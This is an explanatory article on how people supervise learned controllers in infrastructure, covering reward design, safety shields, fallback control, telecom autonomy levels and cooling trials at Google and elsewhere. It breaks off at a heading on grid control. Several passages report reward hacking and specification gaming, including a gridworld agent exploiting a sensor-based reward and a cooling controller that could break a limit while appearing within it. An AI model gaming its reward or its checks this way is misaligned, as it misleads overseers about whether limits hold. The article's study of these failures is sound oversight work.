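# Oversight of learned controllers in data centers, power grids and communication networks

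## How learned controllers run infrastructure and how people supervise them

Data centers, power grids and communication networks run largely under automatic control. Software reads temperatures, voltages or traffic volumes, compares them with the operators' targets, and adjusts pumps, generators or routers. Engineers have traditionally written the rules for these adjustments by hand. Some operators now give part of the job to learned controllers, which choose actions using a model trained on data. Google, for instance, has used one to cool its data centers. How well people can supervise such a controller depends a good deal on where it sits in the system, how fast it acts, and how its designers stated its goal.

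### The closed loop and its layers

In a closed loop, a system measures, acts and measures again without a person carrying out each action. A home thermostat is an everyday example. If the owner chooses 20 °C and the room is at 18 °C, the thermostat turns on the boiler, keeps measuring as the room warms, and turns the boiler off at 20 °C. The chosen temperature is the setpoint, the target value that equipment is set to maintain. A more advanced thermostat might predict, from data on previous evenings, that the radiators will give off heat for another ten minutes, and so turn the boiler off at 19.5 °C. The cycle then has five steps: measure, predict, choose, act and measure again.

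NIST, the US standards institute, describes industrial plants in the same way in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor takes a measurement, a controller uses it and the setpoint to work out a command, and an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor carries out the command. A boiler would be open loop if it followed a fixed timetable however warm the room was, and in manual mode if its owner switched it on and off.

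A plant contains many loops, often nested so that a slower one supplies the setpoint for a faster one. From fastest to slowest, the usual layers are:

- **Protection devices.** A protective relay opens a breaker within milliseconds when the current on a line passes a limit. Its local programming lets it act without instructions from the control center.
- **Local controllers.** Small industrial computers beside the equipment hold one setpoint each, such as the water temperature in a single chiller.
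- **Supervisory control.** Central software collects data from many sites and sends new setpoints down to them. In one of NIST's examples it polls field devices every 5 or 60 seconds.
- **Operators.** People watch the plant on screens, change setpoints and deal with whatever the automation cannot handle.

Learned models can be used at several of these layers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight partner agencies. The document places predictive models anywhere from field devices up to site-wide supervision, and large language models mostly in the business networks above, where they may work on exported data. A learned controller for cooling or power flow typically sits in the supervisory layer and sends setpoints. This limits the harm from one bad setpoint, because the local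 controllers keep their own limits and the relays still trip.

Protective relays give less protection against a cascading failure, in which one failure overloads or disables other parts, which then fail in turn. Each relay protects only its own equipment, so every relay may work as designed while the failure spreads. In NIST's example, a grid operator loses the microwave link that carries its monitoring and control signals, and a large generating unit goes offline as a result. A substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a blackout that can also stop water treatment and pipelines.

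### Four kinds of controller

Hand-written rules are still the normal way to control infrastructure. In a large building's cooling plant, engineers draw on experience and basic physics to write a "sequence of operations" that sets when each machine starts and what setpoint it receives. Anyone with the training can read the rules and work out what the plant will do next. According to *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), the weakness of these rules is that there are too many combinations of setpoints to work through, and the best one changes with the weather, the load and the condition of the equipment.

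Optimization over a physical model is the older alternative. In model predictive control, a program simulates the plant with equations, compares possible sequences of actions, applies the first step of the best permitted one and then starts again. The limits appear in the program as explicit inequalities. The drawback is that engineers have to build, validate and maintain a model for each building.

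Reinforcement learning (RL) uses recorded or simulated operation to train a controller to choose actions that raise a numerical score, called the reward, over time. It does not require a detailed physical model.

LLM agents are large language models that can call tools and change systems as well as write text. They suit slower and less regular work, such as finding the cause of a fault. *Networks that reason and act* (2026), from the equipment maker Ericsson, gives agents a central role in analyzing a network and planning actions, but leaves functions with strict real-time requirements to dedicated systems. Eckert and Clemm (2026), in *AI for Autonomous Networking*, a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, report that operators very rarely use such agents for the components that change a network's configuration directly, where a wrong guess could cause a larger problem than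 the one it was meant to solve. They propose that language models write the control software instead, so that engineers can test it in simulation before it runs. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used" to make safety decisions in industrial plants.

### The goal as a formula

Luo and colleagues wrote out the RL task for a chiller plant, the machinery that makes cold water for air conditioning. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

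$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \le a_t \le y \quad \text{and} \quad c(s_t,\dots,s_{T_c}) \le u$$

- $\pi$ is the policy, the mapping from each situation to an action. Training searches for the best one.
- $t$ counts time steps, here of five minutes each, and $T$ is the last step that counts.
- $r_t$ is the reward in step $t$. Here it is the energy used in that step with a minus sign, so that a higher score means less energy.
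- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At 0.99, a saving one day (288 steps) ahead counts for about 6% of the same saving now.
- $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything uncertain, such as weather and load, when the controller follows $\pi$.
- $a_t$ is the action, a set of setpoints and on/off commands, and $x$ and $y$ are its lowest and highest permitted values.
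- $s_t$ is the state, meaning the sensor readings. The function $c$ boils a run of readings down to one number, for example the highest temperature up to step $T_c$, and $u$ is the limit on that number.

The limit on actions is stronger than the limit on readings, because a program can guarantee it by never sending a value outside the range, whereas keeping readings within their limit depends on predicting how the plant will respond.

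Constraints also differ in whether they bind at every moment. In *RL2Grid*, a set of test problems built with grid operators, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) note that power systems mostly need instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every point in time. Existing RL methods more easily handle cumulative constraints, which cap a total over a longer period. Training typically adds a penalty to the score for exceeding each cap. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that the resulting guarantee is only statistical. The total stays under a threshold on average over many runs, but a single run can still exceed it. A controller could therefore satisfy such a limit even if a transformer burned out from overheating in one run out of a thousand.

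Designers can also put safety inside the reward. The standard reward in RL2Grid is a weighted sum of three terms, for keeping the grid running, avoiding overloaded lines and saving money. If the weight on overloads is low enough, a controller can earn a higher reward by overloading a line to save money. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates safety from the reward. In its transmission task, the reward is the negative operating cost, while line overloads and shortfalls in reserve power count toward separate safety costs. An evaluator can then see when a controller saves money by breaking limits, which a single score might hide.

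### Wrong goals and other faults

Reward misspecification is a gap between what the reward measures and what its designers wanted. More precisely, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to rank outcomes in the order its designers would. Misspecification can lead to reward hacking, in which training raises the score but makes the real result worse.

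*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts the gaps between a reward and the intended goal into three types, and each has a plausible counterpart in infrastructure. The reward may weight its terms wrongly, for example by counting overloads too little relative to fuel costs. It may rely on a poor measure, such as one thermometer for a whole server hall. Or its scope may be too narrow. A reward that counts the electricity used by the chillers but not by the server fans will favor warmer air, even if the fans then use more extra electricity than the chillers save.

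Four other faults can look much the same from the control room:

- **A missing constraint.** The reward counts energy correctly, but nobody entered the minimum water flow for a chiller, and the controller runs the machine below it.
- **A wrong prediction.** The goal and limits are right, but on a day hotter than any in the training data the model forecasts 26 °C and the hall reaches 31 °C.
- **A sensor fault.** A thermometer reads three degrees low, so the controller keeps the hall three degrees too warm.
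- **An ordinary software bug.** A program sends a setpoint in Fahrenheit to a machine that expects Celsius.

If a controller would still do the wrong thing with perfect sensors, forecasts and code, the fault lies in its reward or its constraints. The distinction between those two is partly a matter of convention, since a designer could also have penalized chiller damage in the reward. Sensor faults and software bugs can occur in any automated plant, whether or not its controller is learned.

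A sensor that works correctly can still be the wrong thing to reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) demonstrates this in a small simulated cleaning task, where the reward was based on a sensor's report instead of the actual cleaning. Training on that reward alone produced two ways of exploiting the difference. Adding a penalty for these exploits eliminated them and recovered much of the actual cleaning performance. However, someone had to find the exploits first, which is harder in a power grid than in a simple simulation.

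### Shields and fallback controllers

A safety shield is a separate check that blocks or replaces a controller's action before it reaches the equipment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two common forms. When the controller chooses among fixed options, the shield removes the unsafe ones. When the controller sets a continuous value, such as a temperature, the shield can move the proposed value to a safe one. In the chiller plants that Luo and colleagues studied, the building management system served as the shield, running safety checks that could change an action before it reached the machines.

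A fallback controller is a simpler, usually rule-based controller that takes over when operators or software switch off the learned one. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that an alarm alone is not enough, because the system also needs a backup and a defined condition, or trigger, for switching to it. The same survey recommends that protective layers rely on partly independent evidence. A shield that reads the same broken thermometer as the controller will not catch the resulting mistake. If the trigger is too sensitive, the plant will keep switching to the fallback unnecessarily and lose the benefit of the learned controller. There is usually one more step below the fallback. NIST advises designing plants to degrade gradually, from full automation to an emergency mode with more operator involvement, and finally to manual operation.

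### Forms of human supervision

Research on sharing control between people and machines is much older than machine learning in infrastructure. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Four forms cover most of the ways people and machines share control of infrastructure.

With **advice only**, the software recommends and a person decides and acts. The operator needs time to consider the recommendation, live plant data to check it against, and the skill to run the plant without the software. CISA suggests putting such recommendations through the plant's existing change procedures.

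With **approval of each action** (human in the loop), the software prepares an action and waits for a person to approve it. The person can do less of the work but must understand the action and its likely effect well enough to refuse it. The number of decisions soon becomes a problem, since a controller that acts every five minutes needs 288 approvals a day. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists disengaged users and meaningless approvals as an unsolved problem with this role. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can approve every step of a long chain, and recommends choosing where humans decide based on risk and reversibility.

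In **monitoring with override** (human on the loop), the software acts while a person watches. Each action usually takes the person little effort, but a problem takes a great deal. They have to notice it during a long quiet shift, find its cause and step in before damage occurs, and they may then have to run the plant by hand. CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. It also warns of deskilling, the loss of a person's ability to do a task because a machine usually does it. Its remedies include training staff to check the software's output with other instruments or their own senses. Deskilling matters most for this form of supervision because the override depends on the operator's ability to take over.

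**No supervision during operation** has always been the norm for protective relays, because no person can react in milliseconds. People set limits and run tests beforehand, and read logs afterwards. Some nominal supervision also belongs in this category. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for software security, does not count an operator as oversight if they cannot meet the conditions of the role. By that standard, a person with an override button and ten seconds to diagnose a grid fault is not supervising the controller.

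### The telecom industry's autonomy levels

Telephone companies have their own automation scale, modeled on the one for self-driving cars. TM Forum, the industry's main association for operations standards, published a version in its *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) that divides network management into five tasks and records who performs each. "Intent" here means a statement of the outcomes a network should deliver, without the steps for reaching them.

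| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 Assisted | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2 Partial | System | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3 Conditional | System | System | Both | Both | People |
| 4 High | System | System | System | System | Both |
| 5 Full | System | System | System | System | System |

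Ratings up to Level 4 apply to selected scenarios, each combining one kind of operation with one part of the network, so an operator that announces Level 4 may have reached it in only one scenario. According to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026), TM Forum had validated 40 scenarios at 17 operators by June 2026, while most operators stood between Levels 2 and 3 overall. One validated system, at Australia's NBN Co, uses an AI agent to predict when atmospheric conditions will degrade wireless service, then devise and carry out a fix, with automatic rollback. This system is an exception to the caution Eckert and Clemm describe, but it runs without human intervention only "in the standard operational flow". A research firm that tracks 50 operators found none that had stopped having a person review exceptions.

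The levels record who does the work, but not who can stop it. 3GPP, the body that standardizes mobile networks, divides tasks the same way in *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* and adds a rule that, at every level, a decision a person has reviewed overrides a conflicting one from the system. The rule helps only where a person has reviewed a decision, and at Level 4, where the system decides by itself, there may be no such decision.

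### Four questions for any system

Labels such as "human in the loop" or "Level 4" leave a good deal open, and four questions fill in most of it.

1. **How did the designers state the goal?** The answer covers the reward or written instruction, and which limits stood outside it as constraints.
2. **What checked the action before it took effect?** This could be a shield, a simulation, a person, or nothing.
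3. **What could a person see and stop?** A stop button is of little use to someone whose screen shows the problem too late.
4. **What took over afterwards?** *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists this among its open questions for agents whose users have only activity logs and an emergency off switch. In infrastructure it needs an answer in advance, because the servers still need cooling after someone has switched the controller off.

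## Cooling control at Google and in two commercial buildings

In 2018 Google announced that a learned controller was directly running the cooling plants of several data centers. Operators had previously carried out the software's recommendations by hand. Most public knowledge of the system comes from short company posts. Luo and colleagues describe in much more detail a closely related system, which Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-management company Trane Technologies tested in two commercial buildings.

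### From recommendations to direct control

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the earlier system. Engineers trained neural networks on records of temperatures, power, pump speeds and setpoints from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy use of the whole building divided by that of its computers. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour. The software could use these forecasts to check a recommendation against the plant's operating limits before anyone acted on it.

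In a test at a live data center, the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40%. Evans and Gao report that this reduced overhead, the electricity that goes to anything other than the computers, by 15%. At a site with a PUE of 1.20, for example, overhead would fall from 0.20 to 0.17 and total electricity use by only 2.5%. Their evidence is a chart of one typical day, on which PUE dropped when staff turned the recommendations on and rose when they turned them off. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), Lazic and colleagues criticized the 40% claim in 2018 because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it.

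The push for direct control came from the operators. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that operators had learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. Dan Fuenffinger, one of those operators, also said in a comment quoted by DataCentreNews UK that automation allowed finer and more frequent adjustments with fewer mistakes.

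When staff had to judge and enter every recommendation, their time limited how often they could adjust the plant. Direct control removed that limit, but it also removed a person's judgment on each action, so Google needed other checks.

### The five-minute cycle and its eight safeguards

Every five minutes, the software in Google's cloud takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. Of the combinations that satisfy its safety constraints, the software picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it to the data center. The local control system checks the instructions again and then carries them out.

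Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Two of them act before an instruction reaches the equipment, two work continuously, and four deal with leaving AI control:

1. **Uncertainty estimation.** The software calculates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
2. **Two-layer verification.** The cloud software checks an action against a list of constraints that the operators wrote. The local control system then checks it against constraints of its own.
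3. **Constant communication** between the cloud software and the plant.
4. **Continuous monitoring** for violations of the safety constraints.
5. **Automatic failover** to a neutral state if the AI system does violate them.
6. **Smooth transfer** during a failover, so that the equipment does not change settings abruptly.
7. **Rules as backup.** The site's ordinary hand-written rules serve as the fallback controller.
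8. **Human override**, which is always available and takes precedence over any AI action.

Uncertainty estimation matters because the software searches through billions of possible actions. A network's predictions are least reliable for combinations of settings that rarely appear in its training data, and some of its errors will make a bad action appear to use little energy. A search for the lowest predicted energy use tends to select those actions. Discarding uncertain predictions first makes this less likely.

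With the double check, the local system can still reject an instruction if the cloud software has a bug or the instruction arrives corrupted. Both checks enforce only the limits that someone has written down, and the operators can change those limits without any retraining.

Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the rule-based controller then takes over. Managers can also watch the system and see its confidence in each proposed change, which gives them some chance to intervene before a violation. However, Gamble and Gao do not define the "neutral state", specify how large a violation triggers a failover, or say what happens if the plant loses contact with the cloud.

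### Google's savings and the narrower operating range

Google measured the savings in kilowatts per ton, the electricity needed for each unit of cooling. Compared with the period before AI control, the savings were 12% when direct control began and about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million over the same period.

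Their chart cannot confirm that explanation. It plots a trailing twelve-month average, so some of the rise could come from older months dropping out. The baseline is also historical, so a mild winter or a repaired chiller could affect the comparison. The 30% is not directly comparable with the 40% from 2016, which measured total cooling energy at a single site.

Gamble and Gao write that Google deliberately gave up some savings for safety and reliability by keeping the system within a narrower operating range, which it planned to widen as the technology matured. For instance, if a plant can run with water between 5 and 12 °C, its operators might allow the controller only 6 to 9 °C. A mistake by the controller then does less harm, and the plant stays in conditions its operators know well.

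Even within that range, the controller surprised them. Fuenffinger described how it took advantage of winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Such surprises can be useful, but they also make supervision harder, because an operator who sees an unfamiliar setting has to decide whether it is saving energy or is the start of a fault.

Public sources do not fully establish what kind of algorithm Google used. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data centers as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, since Google may have used predictive control instead. Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, say the core of their own algorithm is similar to the one in the data centers. The label makes little difference for oversight, because Google's system and theirs both predict the results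 of many possible actions, remove the risky ones and choose from the rest the one expected to use the least energy.

### The reward and 83 constraints

Luo and colleagues' controller, BCOOLER, ran one chiller plant that served several buildings on a university campus and another in a complex with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. These plants were harder to control than Google's because demand changed with the number of people in the buildings and the controller had to coordinate several chillers.

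The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. It did not include comfort, wear on the machines or safety, so these had to be handled through constraints. It also left out energy used elsewhere in the building, such as by fans, which may have to work harder when the water is warmer. An upper limit on the water temperature keeps this extra energy use small. In one of the paper's examples, the limit was 45 °F (about 7 °C), and BCOOLER raised the water temperature to that limit.

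The team arrived at the constraints through long discussions with Trane and the facility managers:

- **59 action constraints** limited what the controller could send, such as a chiller setpoint of at most 42 °F.
- **24 observation constraints** limited what the sensors could show afterwards, such as a water temperature that must stay below 45 °F. BCOOLER could not guarantee these.

Some limits were much more complicated than a single number. One constraint on a temperature $t_1$ read:

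$$t_1 \le \min\Big(h_3,\; 3+\max\Big(h_1,\min\Big(l_1,\; l_1+\tfrac{h_1-l_1}{h_2-l_2}(o_1-l_2)\Big)\Big)\Big)$$

The other symbols stand for either sensor measurements or values that the facility manager chose. The fraction makes the limit vary linearly between $l_1$ and $h_1$ as $o_1$ moves between $l_2$ and $h_2$. The formula then adds a margin of 3 degrees and caps the result at $h_3$. Managers could change some of these values, so the limit could move even if conditions in the plant stayed the same.

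The team considered subtracting a penalty for violations from the reward instead. They found it very hard to get people to name specific penalties, for example how many kilowatt-hours should count as equivalent to one degree of excess warmth in a clinic. They therefore kept the observation constraints outside the reward and used them to filter actions.

### How BCOOLER chose an action

BCOOLER used an ensemble of ten neural networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Each network took 50 sensor readings and 12 possible settings as input and made 25 predictions about the next 15 minutes, one for energy and one for each observation constraint. The energy prediction was a plain average over that period, without the discount factor in the general formula, partly because facility managers found a fixed period easier to understand. The team retrained the networks every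 day on all the data up to that day.

The average of the ten predictions served as the forecast, and their standard deviation as a measure of uncertainty. If the networks disagreed strongly about an action, BCOOLER treated it as risky. Every five minutes it went through four steps:

1. Generate up to about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the action constraints, most of them close to the current settings.
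2. Predict the energy use and the constrained readings for each one.
3. Remove every action whose prediction, plus the uncertainty, exceeds a limit.
4. Choose the action with the lowest energy use, again after adding the uncertainty.

Luo and colleagues write steps 3 and 4 in terms of means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$. With the signs rearranged, the rule is:

$$\text{keep } a \text{ if } \mu_c(a)+\alpha\,\sigma_c(a)\le u, \qquad \text{then minimize } \mu_E(a)+\alpha\,\sigma_E(a)$$

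Here $a$ is a possible action, $c$ a constrained reading, $u$ its limit and $E$ the energy use. $\alpha$ determines how cautious the controller is, and the team set it to 1.

Suppose, to take a made-up example, that the water must stay at or below 7.0 °C and that BCOOLER is comparing three actions:

| Action | Predicted peak temperature | With uncertainty | Predicted power | With uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
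| A | 6.8 ± 0.4 °C | 7.2 °C | 400 ± 10 kW | 410 kW |
| B | 6.5 ± 0.2 °C | 6.7 °C | 430 ± 40 kW | 470 kW |
| C | 6.4 ± 0.1 °C | 6.5 °C | 445 ± 10 kW | 455 kW |

Action A has the lowest predicted power, and its predicted temperature is within the limit. Adding the uncertainty raises that temperature to 7.2 °C, which is above the limit, so BCOOLER removes A. B has a lower predicted power than C, but the networks disagree more about B. The pessimistic estimate is 470 kW for B and 455 kW for C, so BCOOLER chooses C.

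About 5% of the time, or some 14 times a day, BCOOLER explored instead. It still removed A, but then counted uncertainty in an action's favor. B would score 390 kW (430 minus 40) and C 435 kW, making B the more likely choice. Exploring uses some extra energy in the short run but gives the networks data on settings for which they have little.

The safety margin in this rule is modest. If forecast errors followed a bell curve with the estimated spread, an action exactly at the cutoff would break its limit about one time in six. Disagreement among the ten networks is also an imperfect measure of error, because they all learn from the same records and can make the same mistake.

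Hand-written rules still determined how many chillers ran, which was one of the biggest decisions. A chiller was not allowed to turn on and off more than once every two hours, and a model with a 15-minute horizon could not account for that limit. BCOOLER also did not control the order in which the chillers took turns, because the effects of that order lasted for weeks.

### The trials and their results

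To compare BCOOLER with Trane's rule-based controller, the team alternated them daily at each plant, so both faced similar weather and a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. The team excluded the first two hours after each switch, when the previous controller still affected the plant, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the rule-based controller on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use complex. This is better evidence than Google's before-and-after comparison. The rule-based controller was also a stronger baseline than usual, since staff had tuned it while preparing the buildings for the trial.

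The savings were largest in cool weather and at low loads, because on hot, busy days the machines run close to full capacity and leave less to optimize. Savings also grew over time, as they had at Google. Luo and colleagues suggest that more data, software fixes during the trial, or autumn weather that left more room for improvement may have caused the growth, but they could not separate these effects. They also could not measure how much each design choice had contributed, because that would have meant running different versions side by side for longer than the trials allowed.

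BCOOLER stayed within the observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller it replaced. By that measure it was about as safe, but the comparison also revealed problems with the constraints.

### What went wrong

#### Limits that were too tight

Sometimes BCOOLER had no permitted action. Each limit seemed reasonable by itself, but together they ruled out every combination of settings. Engineers had to trace the conflict and ask the facility manager which limits were necessary.

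Other limits were so tight that the old controller broke them too. The team also found cases in which the constraints prevented BCOOLER from taking an action that it would have chosen and that the old controller did take. They worked with Trane to relax those constraints. Relaxing them requires some care, because a limit that the old controller regularly breaks may be unnecessary, or it may be an important limit that the plant has been violating.

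A facility manager can easily recognize a problem when they see it. Listing every possible problem in advance, in mathematical form, is much harder, and these managers had never had to do it. Network operators face a similar difficulty when they turn intents into machine-readable targets.

The methods that Luo and colleagues describe mainly catch limits that are too tight. When limits conflict, the controller has no permitted action, and a comparison with the old controller shows which actions the new one is not allowed to take. A missing limit produces neither signal, so the controller runs the plant in a way that nobody thought to forbid until a person or a machine detects the consequences.

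#### A model that ignored its own actions

Early versions of the networks predicted energy use quite accurately but made almost no use of the settings. The old controller followed fixed rules, so many settings hardly changed in its records, and a network could predict well from weather and load alone. Such a network was useless for choosing an action because it predicted nearly the same energy use whatever the controller did. The uncertainty estimate might not reveal this fault, since ten networks that shared it could still agree closely.

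The team found the problem with unit tests, small checks of the kind that programmers use on ordinary software. Each test changed one setting, held everything else fixed and compared the predicted effect with the effect that engineers expected. The records showed, for example, that at a load of about 200 tons (a unit of cooling) two chillers used more energy than one, while at 800 tons they used less. If a network predicted no difference, it failed the test. The team drew up a few dozen such relationships from engineering knowledge and past data, and combined the results into one score:

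$$\text{score} = \text{average over relationships of } \frac{|\text{predicted change} - \text{expected change}|}{\text{typical size of the change}}$$

A lower score is better, and the team came to rely mainly on the score when deciding whether to deploy a new model. To improve it, they cut the inputs from 176 available sensor readings to 50. They accepted somewhat worse ordinary predictions in exchange for a model that captured the effects of its actions.

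Even so, the networks did not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. The team solved this by training only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much. Records of the old controller's safe operation were thus not enough to teach BCOOLER the effects of its actions, so it had to try them on the real plant. This is one reason the filter and the exit to rule-based control mattered so much.

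#### Drifting sensors

Temperature readings slowly drifted from the correct values, then jumped when technicians recalibrated the sensors. The team also found missing data, sensors stuck on one value, and sensors whose units did not match those in the constraints. Automated checks caught many of these faults. The team found others only when someone was watching BCOOLER closely or after the system had ejected it.

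BCOOLER learned to compensate for some of the sensor drift. In one example, the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the main sensor on the shared pipe, so a setpoint of 45 °F produced a reading of 43 °F at the main sensor. BCOOLER raised the setpoint to 47 °F, which brought the main sensor's reading to 45 °F, exactly at the limit.

Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, which it is if the main sensor is right. But if the chiller's sensor is right, the water is really at 47 °F and the controller has broken the limit while appearing to stay within it. The difference between the two sensors doesn't show which is wrong, so someone would have to check with a third thermometer.

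### How the controller lost control

The rule-based controller ran each plant by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but the plant accepted them only after an operator at Trane had turned on a switch. Two conditions ejected it automatically:

- It had violated a constraint by more than the permitted amount.
- It had failed to produce any action, because of a bug or conflicting constraints.

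Trane and the team from DeepMind and Google could also each turn BCOOLER off whenever they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. Someone at Trane then had to turn it back on by hand before it could resume.

Either team could shut off AI control manually, but only Trane could restart it afterward, which gave someone a reason to find the cause first. Luo and colleagues do not say whether an automatic ejection also required a manual restart. The automatic check detects violations only after they occur, and it depends on the sensors. In the 47 °F example, a faulty main sensor would not have triggered it.

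### Other ways to train a cooling controller

In 2024, Meta described a controller that it had trained in a physics-based simulation of its buildings, starting from real sensor records. BCOOLER's developers, by contrast, had no accurate simulator and had to learn from the plants themselves. Because Meta used a simulation, mistakes in training could not overheat any servers. Meta could also train the controller on weather that the data center had never experienced.

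Meta's controller also had a narrower task, setting only how much outside air the fans supply to cool the servers, as most of the company's data centers use outside air for cooling. Conventional control loops still manage temperature and humidity. In a pilot that began in 2021, the supply fans used 20% less energy and the site used 4% less water on average, and Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centers. The fan savings cannot be compared with BCOOLER's, which cover a whole chiller plant. Meta's account does not describe a fallback controller or a way for operators to override the software.

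Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that simulators are accurate enough for training cooling controllers. They trained a controller on historical records from a large commercial data center and used it to control the cooling units in the server rooms. In 2,000 hours of experiments, it cut cooling energy use by 14–21% without violating any safety or operating limits.

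Unlike BCOOLER's designers, they put the temperature limits inside the reward:

$$r = r_0-\beta_1\sum_m f_m^3-\beta_2\sum_n \ln\!\big(1+e^{T_n-\rho_T}\big)-\beta_3\sum_m o_m-\beta_4\sum_m \ln\!\big(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\big)$$

- $f_m$ is the fan speed of cooling unit $m$. It enters as a cube because fan power rises with the cube of speed.
- $o_m$ is how far the unit's cold-water valve is open.
- $T_n$ is the temperature at sensor $n$ in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers, and $\rho_T$ its limit.
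- $L_m$ is the temperature of the air leaving unit $m$, and $\rho_L$ its limit.
- $r_0$ is a constant, and the four $\beta$ weights set how much each term counts.

The logarithm acts as a gradual penalty. Before weighting, it is about 0.05 when an aisle is three degrees below its limit, 0.7 at the limit and 3 when it is three degrees above. The formula does not forbid an overheated aisle, so safety depends on well-chosen weights, which Luo and colleagues found hard to obtain.

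Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out another drawback of penalties in *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control*. A controller that learns by trial and error must experience unsafe conditions before a penalty can teach it to avoid them. They tested an alternative that changes each action only as much as needed to keep the temperature safe. In simulation, this produced 94.5–99% fewer violations than penalties did. Zhan and colleagues avoided unsafe experiments during training by having their controller learn only from existing records.

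### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Learned cooling control is now a commercial product, but Zhan and colleagues write that most data centers still rely on conventional controllers, which staff tune by hand and run conservatively to prevent overheating.

Many operators are wary of going further. Smolaks (2025), in *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, reports that the Uptime Institute, a data center standards and research organization, asked 630 respondents which operational decisions they would leave to an adequately trained AI system. Of these, 73% would let it analyze sensor data and alarms, but only 35% would let it control equipment, and 14% would let it change configurations. Common objections included loss of control, opaque decisions, unclear responsibility for the outcome, and harm to how staff acquire skills.

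*Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that expectations of AI's operational benefits fell slightly, and that trust remained highest for lower-risk uses such as sensor analysis. The Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) reports that only 40% of operators named fewer human errors as a potential benefit, down 11 percentage points in a year.

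Some of this caution may be excessive. Smolaks calls cooling one of the most promising uses of AI in data centers and considers its efficiency gains proven. One vendor, Vigilent, has applied machine learning to cooling since 2008 and says its product has never caused an outage. If its AI controls develop a problem, its fail-safes switch to full cooling. Full cooling wastes electricity but protects the servers, whereas a power grid has no equally simple safe setting.

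New projects still begin with trials. The IT company NTT Data and the air-conditioning manufacturer Daikin planned to start one in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*. Their system predicts server temperatures and adjusts the cooling to match.

*LC-Opt* (2025) presents a set of simulated test problems for liquid cooling and proposes steps for moving a controller from the laboratory to a working data center. Developers would first train the controller and its safety checks in simulation, then test it with real control hardware. Next it would run in "shadow mode", where it receives live data and computes actions but the plant does not carry them out. Operators could then compare its choices with those of the existing controller at no risk. Only after this would it control a non-critical part of the plant under supervision.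 Shadow mode does not show how the plant would have responded to the controller's choices, a limitation that BCOOLER's history makes clear.

### What outsiders cannot check

Nearly all the evidence comes from the organizations that built or ran these systems. When Google announced direct control, the trade journal Electronics Cooling (2018) noted that much of Google's data was unpublished. Google has described its eight safeguards, but not the constraints they enforce or how many data centers the 30% figure is based on. Outsiders cannot correct that figure for weather or new equipment.

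Luo and colleagues published much more, including the algorithm, the range of each setting at one plant and several of their own mistakes. Another team could use that information to build a similar controller and test it elsewhere, but would also need the plants' sensor data to repeat the original analysis. The two field trials lasted three months each, so they don't show how such a controller performs over several years, as equipment ages and the people who wrote its constraints leave.

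These sources report less about supervision than about energy. To judge whether people could see and stop a problem, an outsider would need to know how often each system left AI control, what triggered the exit, and how long a fault had lasted by then. Luo and colleagues mention such exits but don't say how many there were, and neither Google's 2018 announcement nor Meta's account gives any of this information.

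## Reinforcement learning for running a transmission grid

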